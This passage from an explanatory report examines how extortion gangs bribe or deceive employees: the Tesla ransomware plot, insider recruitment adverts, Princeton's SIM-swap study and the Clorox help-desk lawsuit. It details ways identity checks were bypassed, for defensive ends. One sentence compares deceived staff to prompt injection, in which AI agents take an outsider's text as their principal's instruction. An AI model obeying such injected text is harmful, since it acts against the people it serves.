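By this time, however, the employee was working with the FBI. Finfrock says that federal agents directed the employee to ask for assurances, escrow and an advance, so the recordings are poor evidence of what a willing insider would demand. They are more useful for seeing how the group responded, because nothing in the affidavit suggests that Kriuchkov or his partners knew about the FBI.

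### Escrow, a filmed promise and a small advance

On 17 August, Kriuchkov met the employee at a restaurant in Reno. He said that the group had never paid an insider in advance but had used a program called "Exploit" for online escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the job is done. Kriuchkov then used one phone as a wireless hotspot for another and called a partner on WhatsApp, who investigators believed was overseas.

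The partner proposed to deposit the money with a website beforehand and tell the employee how to withdraw it only after he had installed the malware. Escrow works if both sides trust whoever holds the money and agree on how that party will know the job is done. Here the group would choose the website, and the affidavit doesn't record who would have decided whether the employee had done the job properly. The partner also admitted that he couldn't decide by himself whether to pay the employee in cash.

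The employee said he couldn't trust anyone and suggested that the group send $50,000 in bitcoin to Kriuchkov, who could turn it into cash. The partner agreed, on the condition that the employee receive the money only after completing the job. This arrangement would have shown that the group had $50,000 to spend, but Kriuchkov, the recruiter, would have held the money in escrow, and he was planning to return to Russia.

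Kriuchkov also said that the group hoped to get $4 million from Tesla, with $2 million going to the boss. He said that victims usually negotiated, and that one company had paid $4 million after an initial demand for $6 million. The employee's $1 million would be a quarter of the expected ransom and more than the group had ever paid an insider.

On 18 August, Kriuchkov said he had spent all night talking to the group. He said it would pay the employee $1 million but no advance, and had cut his own fee to $250,000. If his figures were accurate, that cut covered half of the increase in the employee's payment. Payments to the boss, the employee and Kriuchkov, plus the cost of the malware, would total $3.5 million of the $4 million, leaving $500,000 for everyone else. Nobody outside the group has confirmed these sums, and a large expected ransom helped make a $1 million bribe sound believable.

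Instead of an advance, Kriuchkov offered to record a video with the employee in which Kriuchkov would promise to pay the $1 million, and he presented this as a contract. No court would enforce it, but the recording might have worked as a hostage in Lambsdorff and Teksoz's sense, because the employee could threaten to give it to the police. Doing so would have exposed the employee's own part in the crime, though, and Kriuchkov, who did not control the money, would probably have been in Russia by then. If the group kept a copy, it could also have used the video to blackmail the employee.

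Kriuchkov applied pressure too, saying that the group had other projects and would drop this one if they couldn't agree. He also mentioned a project at another company that had collapsed because the insider failed. That would explain why the group didn't want to pay first, though it was also a convenient thing to say in a negotiation. The employee still wanted an advance and said he would accept it in bitcoin.

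The group gave in the next day because, according to Kriuchkov, the employee was unhappy. On the evening of 19 August, Kriuchkov promised an advance worth $8,500 to $11,000, depending on the exchange rate. He downloaded Tor Browser, which hides a user's location, onto the employee's phone and started to set up a bitcoin wallet. The employee stopped him and said he would set up the wallet himself. The FBI had told him to do so because it wanted to create the wallet and have access to it.

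The promised advance was about a fifth of what the employee had asked for and about 1% of the total bribe. The group could afford to lose that much if he disappeared. But he would still have had to install the malware before receiving the other 99%, so the advance did little to reduce his risk of not being paid. Accepting it would also have given the group evidence that he had taken a bribe, the sort of leverage he had mentioned on 7 August.

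Even this payment did not arrive. On 21 August, Kriuchkov said that the group had put the project on hold to finish another one, from which it expected a large payout. He insisted that the group had no trouble finding the money for the advance. The employee asked another member of the group by speakerphone when he would be paid, and the man said that was a question for "Pasha". Kriuchkov had already asked Pasha, who wanted them to wait a couple of days.

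Kriuchkov nevertheless gave the employee a phone for contacting the group. He told the employee to leave it in airplane mode until someone called "Kisa" sent a smiley face to his usual WhatsApp account, to delete messages after using it, and to do nothing until the bitcoin arrived. After almost three weeks of meetings, the group had not paid the employee anything or given him any malware.

### The arrest and the sentence

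Kriuchkov had planned to leave Reno on 22 August. After the FBI contacted him, he drove overnight to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket out of the country, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The FBI arrested him in Los Angeles on the 22nd.

A grand jury indicted him on 3 September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware into a Computer Network*. He initially pleaded not guilty, but pleaded guilty in March 2021 under an agreement that provided for four to ten months in prison, as Cimpanu reports in *Russian who tried to hack Tesla last summer pleads guilty*. The charge, conspiracy to intentionally cause damage to a protected computer, carried a maximum of five years.

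In May 2021, Judge Miranda Du sentenced Kriuchkov to ten months, which he had already served, and he faced deportation. She also ordered him to pay about $14,825 for the time the company had spent on the investigation. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* notes that Du put the bribe at $500,000 and did not address the reports of $1 million. According to the affidavit, the employee asked for $1 million and Kriuchkov later said the group had accepted.

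Carter, who performed SIM swaps at AT&T, got 16 months. Finfrock says Kriuchkov's sentence was short because he did no damage, and the company's only real cost was the salaries of the people who worked on the case. He calls this a "loophole", because an employee who reports an offer early also reduces the penalty for the person who made it. The short sentence may do little to discourage other recruiters, although Kriuchkov spent about nine months in custody. His partners avoided that risk by staying abroad.

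### How far one failed attempt can be generalised

Experts disagreed about how unusual the case was. Fortune's *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) reports that cybersecurity specialists called it highly unusual for a ransomware group to recruit someone to plant malware in person. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, said most hackers break in over the internet. Finfrock said he would be surprised if insiders were not helping in the vast majority of ransomware cases, but acknowledged that his experience biased him.

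Finfrock's estimate is hard to reconcile with Verizon's later data from 2026, in which ransomware breaches outnumber all cases of deliberate misuse of access by more than ten to one. If the estimate were right for that period, investigators would have missed thousands of insiders, and no public evidence shows that they miss so many.

The Tesla case can't settle the matter because it became public only after the employee reported it. If the group had recruited people elsewhere and hidden those recruits' involvement as well as Kriuchkov claimed, no court papers would mention them. The court documents describe at least one failed effort at another company, but they don't establish that any attempt succeeded. One refusal is also weak evidence of how many employees would accept such an offer.

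The $1 million is also not a reliable guide to what insiders earn. The group promised that sum to someone who kept asking for more under FBI direction, and it never sent even the small advance. It may have intended to pay him, or to cheat him once the malware was running. The case does show that a group was willing to send someone from Russia and spend weeks courting an employee with no special permissions.

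Finfrock says that Kriuchkov presented the option of delivering the malware by email as a way to make the infection look like an accidental click. A company that found the malware might then have recorded the employee as a victim of deception and reminded him to be more careful. Finfrock recommends that investigators look at employees who click on malicious links before reminding them to be careful, though he doesn't assume that they have been recruited.

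## How extortion gangs recruit insiders

Kriuchkov came from Russia and spent three weeks courting one Tesla employee. Other extortion gangs look for insiders remotely, by posting advertisements online or messaging strangers.

The evidence on these gangs varies in quality. An advertisement shows that someone wanted to recruit, but not that anybody accepted or that the advertiser had any money. Some people who were approached kept the messages or helped investigators, and those records show how recruiters bargained with them. In confirmed cases, an employer, the police or an investigator found that an insider had sold access. Advertisements are the easiest evidence to find, but many promise far more than insiders in the confirmed cases received.

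### Ransomware advertisements in 2021

In August 2021, office workers received emails offering them 40% of a ransom if they launched ransomware inside their employer's network. KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a cybercrime news site, describes a ransom of $1 million, which would have made the employee's share $400,000. *Insider Threat Indicators and Detection*, a page by the risk consultancy Kroll, gives a ransom of $2.5 million, which would have made the share $1 million.

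Crane Hassold of the security company Abnormal Security answered one of the emails under a false identity and kept the sender talking for five days. The sender said he had turned to this offer after failing to trick senior executives into giving up their accounts. He planned to use DemonWare, a ransomware program available free on the code-sharing site GitHub. Abnormal Security traced the email to a young man in Nigeria who said he was saving money to start a social network. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) later reported that Nigerian authorities had arrested a suspect that November.

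A recruiter who offers a share of a future ransom pays nothing until a victim pays, so a man with free software and no savings could promise a large sum. Recipients of his emails could not easily tell him from an established gang. Kroll describes the emails as allegedly the work of "the DemonWare ransomware group".

LockBit, an established gang, ran a ransomware-as-a-service operation, in which a core group supplies the malware and other criminals, known as affiliates, use it to attack companies. When the gang's LockBit 2.0 malware encrypted a computer, it also replaced the desktop wallpaper with a notice that included an ad for insiders. In it, the gang promised "millions of dollars" to people who would supply a login for a company's email or remote-access systems, or run LockBit's malware on a work computer.

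The people most likely to see this wallpaper worked for a company that LockBit had already attacked. They could still have been useful because the notice asked for access to any company, and some viewers would have been outside technicians repairing the damage, who had logins at other companies. The advertisement also cost LockBit nothing to distribute.

BlackMatter, a gang that appeared in 2021, posted on crime forums that it wanted access to corporate networks in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain. Each company had to have more than $100 million in revenue and between 500 and 15,000 computers, and BlackMatter excluded healthcare and government. It offered "3 to 100k" for a network, presumably $3,000 to $100,000, or to work with the seller to make money from the access. The seller had to provide the access first, and BlackMatter would then check it and decide whether to take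 it, so an employee who agreed would have committed the crime before knowing whether BlackMatter would buy it.

BlackMatter's post was open to anyone with access to sell, including hackers who had broken in by themselves. KrebsOnSecurity notes that several recently renamed gangs seemed to be giving up affiliates and buying access instead. Much of this trade goes through initial access brokers, criminals who obtain logins and resell them. Brokers get some logins by recruiting insiders, and others by using malware or guessing passwords. A gang that buys from a broker may be using a bribed employee's login without knowing it.

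Kroll also cites a survey in which 65% of respondents reported that criminals had contacted their employees for access between 7 December 2021 and 4 January 2022, offering bribes from under $500,000 to over $1 million. It would be surprising if two-thirds of the organisations had received such offers within four weeks, so the dates may be those of the survey. The figure counts offers and doesn't show how many employees accepted.

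### The $20,000-a-week offer from Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was an extortion gang that stole data from large companies in 2021 and 2022 and threatened to publish it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), the gang had eight to ten known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents, could not always separate Lapsus$ from groups with overlapping members and methods, so many of its findings cover all of them together.

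Other gangs advertised on crime forums, but Lapsus$ used a public Telegram channel with more than 45,000 subscribers. On 10 March 2022 it posted there that it wanted employees of telecoms companies, software and gaming companies, call centres and server hosts. According to the security company Rapid7, it asked them to provide access through a VPN or Citrix, which staff commonly use to reach company systems from outside the office.

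Rapid7 saw the post as a departure from the gang's earlier reliance on phishing. But sources told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that Lapsus$ had been recruiting on several social media platforms since at least November 2021. In 2021, a leading member who used the names Oklaqq and WhiteDoxbin posted on Reddit offering employees of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week for "inside jobs".

Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security consultancy Unit 221B, says this member had helped found an earlier group, the Recursion Team, whose specialities included SIM swaps. Criminals had long bribed and tricked phone company staff, and Nixon thinks Lapsus$ may have been the first to make it obvious how many other companies were vulnerable to the same methods. Most of the businesses in the March 2022 advertisement had less reason than a phone company to expect criminals to offer their staff bribes.

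Some accounts describe the $20,000 offer as a payment. BleepingComputer's *lapsus hackers took sim swapping attacks to the next level* says the Board found that the group paid as much as $20,000 a week for access to a telecoms company. The Board wrote that Lapsus$ "offered" up to that amount for SIM swaps, and one of its two sources is the KrebsOnSecurity article about the Reddit posts. The Board does not report that any carrier employee received $20,000.

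The offer was far above the known going rate. Defiore, the sales representative who moved at least 19 phone numbers in 2018, averaged about $775 a week. But the offer could still make financial sense, because the money stolen from one well-chosen victim could cover it. One of Defiore's swaps led to the theft of more than $57,000 in cryptocurrency.

It is less clear whether Lapsus$ had the money. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone paid the gang a ransom, but could not rule it out. Other experts said some victims had paid. The money could also have come from theft, since the Board found that the groups it studied sometimes paid access brokers with cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from other victims.

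Advertising in public also worked against Lapsus$. Microsoft interrupted the theft of some of its source code because the gang boasted about the break-in on Telegram before the download had finished. City of London Police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in March 2022. The FBI last observed activity by Lapsus$ that September and thinks the arrests probably explain the gang's decline.

### Advertised prices since 2025

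*Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech*, by the security company Check Point, has the most detailed recent list of prices. Check Point collected the offers from darknet forums, which people reach through anonymising software. ITPro's *Cyber criminals recruiting insiders at specific organizations* dates the list to late 2025.

| Insider wanted | Advertised payment |
|---|---|
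| Telecoms employee, for SIM swaps | Up to $10,000–$15,000 |
| Employee with one-time access or specific information, for example at a cryptocurrency exchange | Typically $3,000–$15,000 |
| Employee of a cloud provider | Up to $10,000 |
| Logistics employee, for customs checks or tampering with shipments | $500–$5,000 |
| Employee of a Russian tax office | $1,000 a week |

Some advertisers sought insiders at specific companies, namely Apple, Samsung, Spotify, Netflix and the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase, Binance, Kraken and Gemini. One offered to pay for access to the systems of the US Federal Reserve or its partner banks, and another asked for full transaction histories from a large European bank.

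The advertised prices for SIM swaps are higher than those in the court cases. Carter typically received $1,000 to $2,000 per swap at AT&T, and the texts to T-Mobile staff in 2024 offered $300. The higher prices may be for customers with large cryptocurrency holdings, or for a series of swaps. Advertisers can also exaggerate, since they have not yet had to pay anyone.

Most of the posts are short and factual, but some play on employees' feelings about their jobs. One from July urged them to "escape the endless work cycle" and promised a five- or six-figure payout. Also in July, a ransomware group with 400 members on Telegram invited insiders, access brokers and professional security testers to use its ransomware and profit from each system they encrypted. An employee who accepted would join the attack as an affiliate rather than sell a login to someone else.

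Check Point says this kind of recruitment is growing, but it doesn't give the number of advertisements from year to year. NordStellar, another security company, found 25 separate darknet posts seeking insiders over twelve months, according to BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web*. That is a small number, about one every two weeks. A significant share of the posts sought staff at social media or cryptocurrency companies.

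NordStellar's count leaves out private chats and any forum its researchers couldn't see, and a single post can reach thousands of people. NordStellar and Check Point both sell services related to the threat they describe. In 2026, ITPro was still quoting the prices Check Point had reported, so repeating the same figures in several publications doesn't make them better established.

### The Medusa approach to a BBC reporter

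In July 2025, a stranger calling himself Syndicate contacted Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. He offered Tidy 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy describes consulting a senior editor and then playing along to see how such deals are made.

Syndicate, who soon shortened his name to Syn, explained that Tidy would hand over his login details and security code, and the gang would hack the BBC and demand a ransom in bitcoin. Syn then raised the offer to 25% of the final payment. He said the gang would aim for 1% of the BBC's total revenue, a sum he put in the tens of millions, and that Tidy would never need to work again. He also asked whether the BBC paid Tidy much, and promised to delete the chat so that nobody would find it.

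Syn said he was the "reach out manager" for Medusa and its only English speaker. Medusa runs a ransomware-as-a-service operation. US authorities had warned in March that it had hacked more than 300 victims in four years. Syn claimed the gang had often made deals with insiders and named a British healthcare company and a US emergency services provider as examples. Tidy reports no confirmation of either deal, and Syn had the same reason as Kriuchkov to make his offer sound routine.

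Tidy said he might be dealing with children or someone trying to entrap him, and asked for proof. Syn sent the address of Medusa's darknet site and invited him to contact the gang on Tox, another secure messaging service. Anyone could have sent the address, but an impostor would have had little reason to invite Tidy to check with the gang. Tidy doesn't say whether he did, so Syn's connection to Medusa is likely but not proven.

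Tidy also asked how he could be sure of getting his money. Syn offered a "trust payment" of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, and sent a link to Medusa's recruitment page on a crime forum, where Tidy could start arranging the deposit. The deposit was meant to guarantee him that sum once he handed over his login, whatever happened to the ransom.

This was a better answer than Kriuchkov's group managed in 2020. That group spent days arguing over an advance of about $10,000 and never sent it, whereas Syn had an offer ready within three days, on a forum the gang already used. The deposit was still small next to the promised reward. With a ransom of $10 million, Tidy's quarter would have been $2.5 million, and the deposit about 2% of that. But most ransomware victims in Verizon's data paid nothing, so the deposit might have been all he received.

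Syn also asked Tidy many questions about the BBC's network, which Tidy says he would not have answered even if he had known the answers. Then Syn sent some computer code and asked Tidy to run it on his work laptop and report the result, so that the gang could see what access he had. Running the code would have made Tidy an accomplice before he had received anything.

After three days, Tidy decided to consult the BBC's information security team. It was a Sunday, so he stalled, planning to speak to colleagues the next morning. Syn said he was not a patient person, asked whether Tidy didn't want to live on a beach in the Bahamas, and set a deadline of midnight on Monday.

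The gang then stopped waiting, and Tidy's phone filled with notifications from the BBC's login app, about one a minute, each asking him to confirm that he was trying to log in. This technique, known as MFA bombing, works if the victim eventually presses "accept", by mistake or to make the requests stop. Tidy was afraid to open the chat in case he touched the wrong button.

He called the security team, who cut off all his BBC access as a precaution, including email, the intranet and internal tools. That evening Syn apologised, saying his team had only been testing the BBC's login page. He said the deal was still open, but when Tidy didn't reply for a few days, Syn deleted his Signal account. The BBC later restored Tidy's access with extra protections.

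Syn apparently assumed that Tidy had high-level access to the BBC's systems, but as a reporter he did not. Tidy is still not sure whether Syn knew he covered cybercrime. Kriuchkov, by contrast, had already met his target and spent a weekend with him before making the offer. If an approach takes only a few messages, a gang can skip getting to know its targets and accept that some will be useless or will publish the conversation.

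The flood of login requests also shows how quickly a recruiter can switch from offering payment to using deception. Tidy says that if he had accepted a request by accident, it would have looked like a normal login or password reset to the BBC's security system. He would have been tricked into giving access, but there would also have been a record of him discussing a bribe. Tidy was safe from suspicion because his editor knew about the conversation. An employee who had secretly considered the offer for three days would have had a strong reason not to call the security team.

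### Insiders who accepted

Lapsus$ did find people willing to help. In a March 2022 report quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, Microsoft said it had "found instances" where the gang got into organisations through recruited employees, or through employees of their suppliers and business partners. This is much stronger evidence than the gang's advertisements, since Microsoft was investigating the attacks and had been a victim itself. The quoted passage doesn't include the organisations' names, the number of recruits or their pay.

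According to Microsoft, a paid accomplice could give the gang their password and then approve the login request on their phone. Or they could install AnyDesk or similar remote-control software on a work computer, which let the gang take over a session that was already logged in. The Board adds that some recruits used their own access to carry out actions for the attackers.

Stronger multi-factor authentication is a limited defence against such people. Some organisations now use number matching, where the employee must enter a code from the login screen before the app approves the request. That makes it hard to approve a stranger's login by accident, as Tidy feared he might, but a willing accomplice can ask the gang for the code. The Board found that physical security keys were the most resilient option, but even a key does not help once an employee has logged in and handed over control of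 the computer.

Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, is another confirmed case. In 2025 the company revealed that criminals had bribed its employees to leak user information, according to *How Cybercriminals Identify, Nurture Insider Threats*. ITPro reports that the attackers claimed to have recruited call agents. These accounts support each other, because a gang might invent an insider to seem powerful, but a company has little reason to.

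The attack on C&M Software in Brazil is the clearest case in which the size of the bribe is public, though it was a theft rather than an extortion. Tidy heard about the developer's arrest a few days before Syn contacted him.

The table compares the developer's payment, as press and police accounts give it, with two earlier cases that have figures for both sides.

| Insider | Payment | Damage | Damage per dollar of bribe |
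|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Defiore, who moved phone numbers | $2,325 | $77,417.50 in restitution | About $33 |
| AT&T employees who worked for Muhammad Fahd | More than $1 million in total | About $201 million, by AT&T's calculation | Up to about $200 |
| C&M Software developer | About $3,000 | About $97 million from one client | About $32,000 |

Defiore and the developer received similar amounts, but the damage at C&M was more than a thousand times greater because of what the developer's login could reach and the skill of the people using it. Defiore could move one customer's number at a time, while the developer's login gave access to systems that moved money between banks. The totals also measure different things. AT&T's, for example, includes money it lost when customers stopped paying for phones and service, and much of that money never reached Fahd.

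None of these insiders received close to the largest sums offered. Kriuchkov promised $1 million, LockBit mentioned millions in its notice, and Syn spoke of a quarter of a ransom in the tens of millions. Fahd paid more than $1 million, but he divided it among several employees over several years. Gangs may have paid large sums to insiders who haven't been caught, but the public cases suggest that recruiters can often get what they need for a few thousand dollars.

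### Call centres, shops and suppliers

Many of the insiders that gangs advertise for are customer service staff, not senior technical staff. Lapsus$ listed call centres in its March 2022 post, and the attackers in the Coinbase case claimed to have recruited call agents. Check Point found an offer for employees of the US cable company Cox Communications to reset customers' email accounts. Staff in these jobs can look up customers' details or change their accounts because they need that access to help callers.

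Large companies often pay outside firms to do this work. These firms, which the Board calls business process outsourcers, may handle customer support, data entry or software development for many clients at once. A single recruit at such a firm could give a gang access to several companies. The advertisements that Check Point collected also sought insiders at Accenture and Genpact, which both do outsourced work for other businesses.

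The client may not be watching for this. The Board found that organisations did not always include suppliers in their plans for managing security risks, and it recommended writing security requirements into supplier contracts. A company can train its own staff to report bribe offers, as Tesla did, but a support agent at an outsourcing firm may have no contact with the client's security team.

Rapid7 responded to the Lapsus$ advertisement by advising least privilege, which means giving staff only the access their jobs require. But a call agent whose job is to reset accounts will always have that ability to sell. The Board suggests that phone companies could learn from banks, which also have to let staff see sensitive personal data but use stronger identity checks and monitor insiders more closely.

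Companies can also apply safeguards to customer accounts instead of employees. Lapsus$ once tried to use illegitimate access to a US phone company to take over accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department personnel, but failed because the accounts had extra safeguards. Carriers could offer similar safeguards more widely, but the Board heard that they also have to serve customers who have lost their identification, are travelling abroad or are escaping domestic abuse.

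Phone shops are especially hard to protect. The Board found that attackers had co-opted shop employees, and it described the jobs as typically low-paid, with little vetting and some staff who are minors. These workers can also move between companies untracked, so a shop may hire someone another carrier has just dismissed for taking bribes.

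## Staff who are deceived rather than paid

An outsider who poses as a customer or colleague can get an honest employee at a phone shop or call centre to move a phone number or reset a password without offering them anything. Better vetting might keep dishonest people out of these jobs, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of deception.

### How the deception works

The outsider first gathers details about the person whose account they want, such as a phone number, job title or manager's name, much of which comes from online profiles and companies that sell personal data. They then call the carrier or the company's help desk, pretend to be that person and report an everyday problem, such as a forgotten password or a faulty SIM card. They ask for something the employee is allowed to do, like resetting the password or registering a new phone for multi-factor authentication. If the employee agrees,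 the outsider tries to log in before the real account holder notices.

Staff can't treat every request to restore access as an attack, because customers and colleagues do lose phones and forget passwords. Someone who has done both has few ways left to prove who they are, so help desks usually offer callers who fail the normal checks a fallback that impostors can also use.

Unlike a bribed employee, who knowingly helps an outsider, a deceived employee believes they are serving their principal, whether that is their employer or the client whose staff they support. They are wrong about who is asking, and would hang up if a colleague told them the caller was an impostor. Prompt injection exploits a similar failure in AI agents, which can mistake an outsider's text for an instruction from their principal.

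### Princeton's test of five phone carriers

In the summer of 2019, researchers at Princeton University tested how easily an impostor could get a carrier to perform a SIM swap (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020, *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*). They opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers and used each account for at least a week to build up a history of calls and texts. Research assistants then phoned customer service, said their SIM card seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new card they already had.

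The assistants played an attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number. If a representative asked for anything else, the assistants said they had forgotten it or gave a wrong answer. The researchers assumed the attacker could also prepare by adding credit to the victim's account and luring the victim into calling a particular number. Otherwise, the assistants just followed a script and kept trying when they failed a check.

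They succeeded in 39 of the 50 calls, or 78%. The table shows how they got through.

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | Passed by naming recent calls | Passed by describing the last payment | Passed no check at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Questions about the last payment did not prove a caller's identity, because anyone could make a payment. An attacker could buy a refill card in a shop, add the credit to the victim's account without logging in, and then give customer service the date and amount. An attacker could also arrange the answers to questions about recent calls. T-Mobile asked for only the last four digits of one recently dialled number, and Verizon asked for two full numbers, but an attacker who had tricked the victim into dialling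 those numbers would know them. On four occasions representatives accepted incoming calls instead, which an attacker can create by phoning the victim.

Lee and colleagues consider this worse than the familiar problem of stolen personal data, because the attacker can create the fact that the carrier will ask about instead of having to find out a secret. Some carriers also asked for addresses, dates of birth, payment card digits or the serial numbers of phones and SIM cards. The simulated attacker didn't have this information, but the researchers rated these questions as insecure too, since a real attacker could often find the answers.

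Four of the carriers also had a much stronger check, a PIN or password, which their representatives always asked for first. It gave little protection, because most representatives moved on to weaker questions when the assistants couldn't supply it. At AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, every caller eventually got one of those questions right. At T-Mobile, callers failed to give the PIN, then failed to read back a one-time code, and still got the number moved by naming a recent call.

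Some representatives tried to help callers pass the identity check. One at AT&T let the caller guess several times at the day of the last payment and said whether the guesses were getting closer. Representatives at US Mobile read out parts of the customer's address or email as hints. They evidently thought they were helping forgetful customers, in which case the hints would have been sensible customer service.

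The nine callers who succeeded at Tracfone and US Mobile never passed a check. Some representatives forgot to ask for identification, and the carriers' systems let them change the SIM card anyway. Callers still succeeded least often at these two carriers, because these carriers didn't ask questions whose answers an attacker could create.

### How far the results apply, and what has changed

Jessica Rosenworcel, as acting chair of the FCC, later cited the study as finding that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeed, which is broader than what it found. The researchers tested only prepaid accounts, which made up 21% of US wireless connections at the time, and they made as many calls to small carriers as to large ones. They also tried one contract account each at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon in December 2019 and found tentative signs of stronger checks. Ten calls per carrier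 is also a small sample. A carrier that gave in to 75% of such callers would still give in to all ten in about one in 18 such tests.

Real attackers, however, can buy the victim's personal data, fake the number they are calling from or ask for a manager, none of which the assistants did. The researchers therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what a real attacker could achieve against these accounts.

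The figures describe the carriers in 2019. In January 2020, T-Mobile told the researchers that, after reviewing their work, it had stopped using call records to identify customers. This closed the route all ten callers had used at T-Mobile, but they might still have got in through another fallback.

The FCC cited the study more than 50 times in its 2023 SIM-swap rules, according to Lee and colleagues. The account lock in those rules addresses a gap the researchers found in September 2019, when they asked the five carriers for extra protection on prepaid accounts and none offered any. Only new test calls could show whether the success rate has fallen.

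Websites can also reduce the damage from a successful deception. The researchers examined 145 sites that texted codes to users and found 17 where a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account, because the site sent both the password reset and the login code to the same phone number.

### Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant

Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023 that forced it to take systems offline and process orders by hand. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the outsourcing company that had run its help desk since 2013. Most of what follows comes from The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, which describes the court filing. The filing gives Clorox's allegations, which Clorox says are supported by recordings of the help-desk calls.

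Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's login without verifying their identity. From January 2023, agents were supposed to send callers to an identity-checking and password-reset tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, they were to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox's help-desk manager also met Cognizant's managers every week to go over the rules.

On 11 August 2023, according to the complaint, a criminal called and asked for a new password for an employee's account at Okta, a login service. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's VPN first. "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the caller replied, in a transcript quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). The agent reset both passwords without asking who was calling. The caller then said their Microsoft multi-factor authentication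 wasn't working, and the agent reset that too.

The criminal called twice more that day about the same account. Agents reset the Microsoft authentication and the Okta login again, and at the caller's request they also changed the phone number that received texted codes. Clorox says nobody ever verified the caller's identity or sent the emails that should have told the employee and their manager about the password reset.

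The attacker then allegedly used this account to study Clorox's network and choose a second victim, an employee in IT security. The attacker made more calls to the help desk and obtained resets for that person's account, which had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to shut down its systems and pause manufacturing.

Cognizant says it provided "a narrow scope of help desk services", did so reasonably, and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, which it called "inept". In its reported reply, Cognizant doesn't address the individual calls. Both companies could be partly right, since the help desk agents may have skipped the required checks and Clorox may have made it too easy to get from one employee's account to control of the network.

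Clorox's fallback procedure also looks weak. A caller could have passed it by finding the manager's name online and working out the username from the employee's email address. If Clorox's account is accurate, the attacker didn't need even that research, and the agents were careless as well as deceived. Nothing in the reported allegations suggests that anyone paid them.

Clorox is seeking $380 million in damages, including $49 million for repairing the harm, plus punitive damages. It has separately reported receiving $100 million from insurers. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* calls the incident a ransomware attack, but The Record notes that Clorox has never confirmed this and that much of the complaint is redacted.

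In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of its lawsuit against Cognizant continue, Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. Clorox's other claims were breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, and gross negligence. The contract limited the damages Clorox could recover, with exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. The judge declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage, according to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Hunton. The judge also viewed password resets as a critical security function, not low-level administrative work. The ruling lets Clorox try to prove its allegations but doesn't decide whether they are true.

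### The attack on Marks and Spencer

In July 2025, Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, described a more carefully prepared impersonation to a parliamentary committee. He said that attackers first got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", appearing as a particular person with that person's details rather than simply turning up and asking for a new password. Norman said that a third party was involved in the point of entry, but the transcript, the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), doesn't record whom the attackers fooled or what they asked for.

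The company noticed the intrusion two days later. It estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance and other recoveries, partly because it had to stop selling online. Norman had a reason to stress the attackers' skill, since a crude trick would reflect worse on his company. But if his description is accurate, asking the caller for personal details would not have exposed the impostor. Norman also said that 50,000 people, including contractors, work on the company's systems, and that an attacker needs to succeed with only one of them.

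### Checks that expose an impostor

An honest employee will usually refuse an impostor if they have a reliable way to recognise one. One option is to hang up and call the person back on a number the organisation had before the request, because an impostor who knows someone's details normally still can't answer their phone. At Clorox, a call to the number that agents had just added to the account would allegedly have reached the attacker.

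Identity checks also work better when callers have to show that they control something, since an impostor can learn facts and recite them. Lee and colleagues recommend a one-time code sent to the customer's phone, email or a backup number registered in advance, or a login through the carrier's website or app. An attacker could still trick the customer into reading out the code, but would then have to deceive two people. The researchers also suggest letting customers choose to allow account changes only in a shop. That would stop a remote caller, but it would give more responsibility to shop staff, whom recruiters also try to bribe.

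Delays help because the real account holder usually knows whether they asked for a change. The researchers suggest that after a failed identity check, a carrier could wait 24 hours before moving the number and notify the customer in the meantime. In their test, this would have delayed every successful swap at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, because all 30 callers had failed to give the PIN. However, honest customers who have lost their phone and forgotten their PIN might have no service for a day. A company could limit this problem by delaying only unusual combinations of changes, such as a new password, an authentication reset and a new phone number on the same day.

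These safeguards are more reliable if the computer system enforces them. Lee and colleagues call for better training but say it isn't enough by itself. They want carriers to hide customers' details from representatives until the caller has proved their identity, which would also keep representatives from giving well-meant hints. A call-back that the employee makes personally stops only impostors, since a bribed employee can claim to have made the call.

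### Why penalties do little against deception

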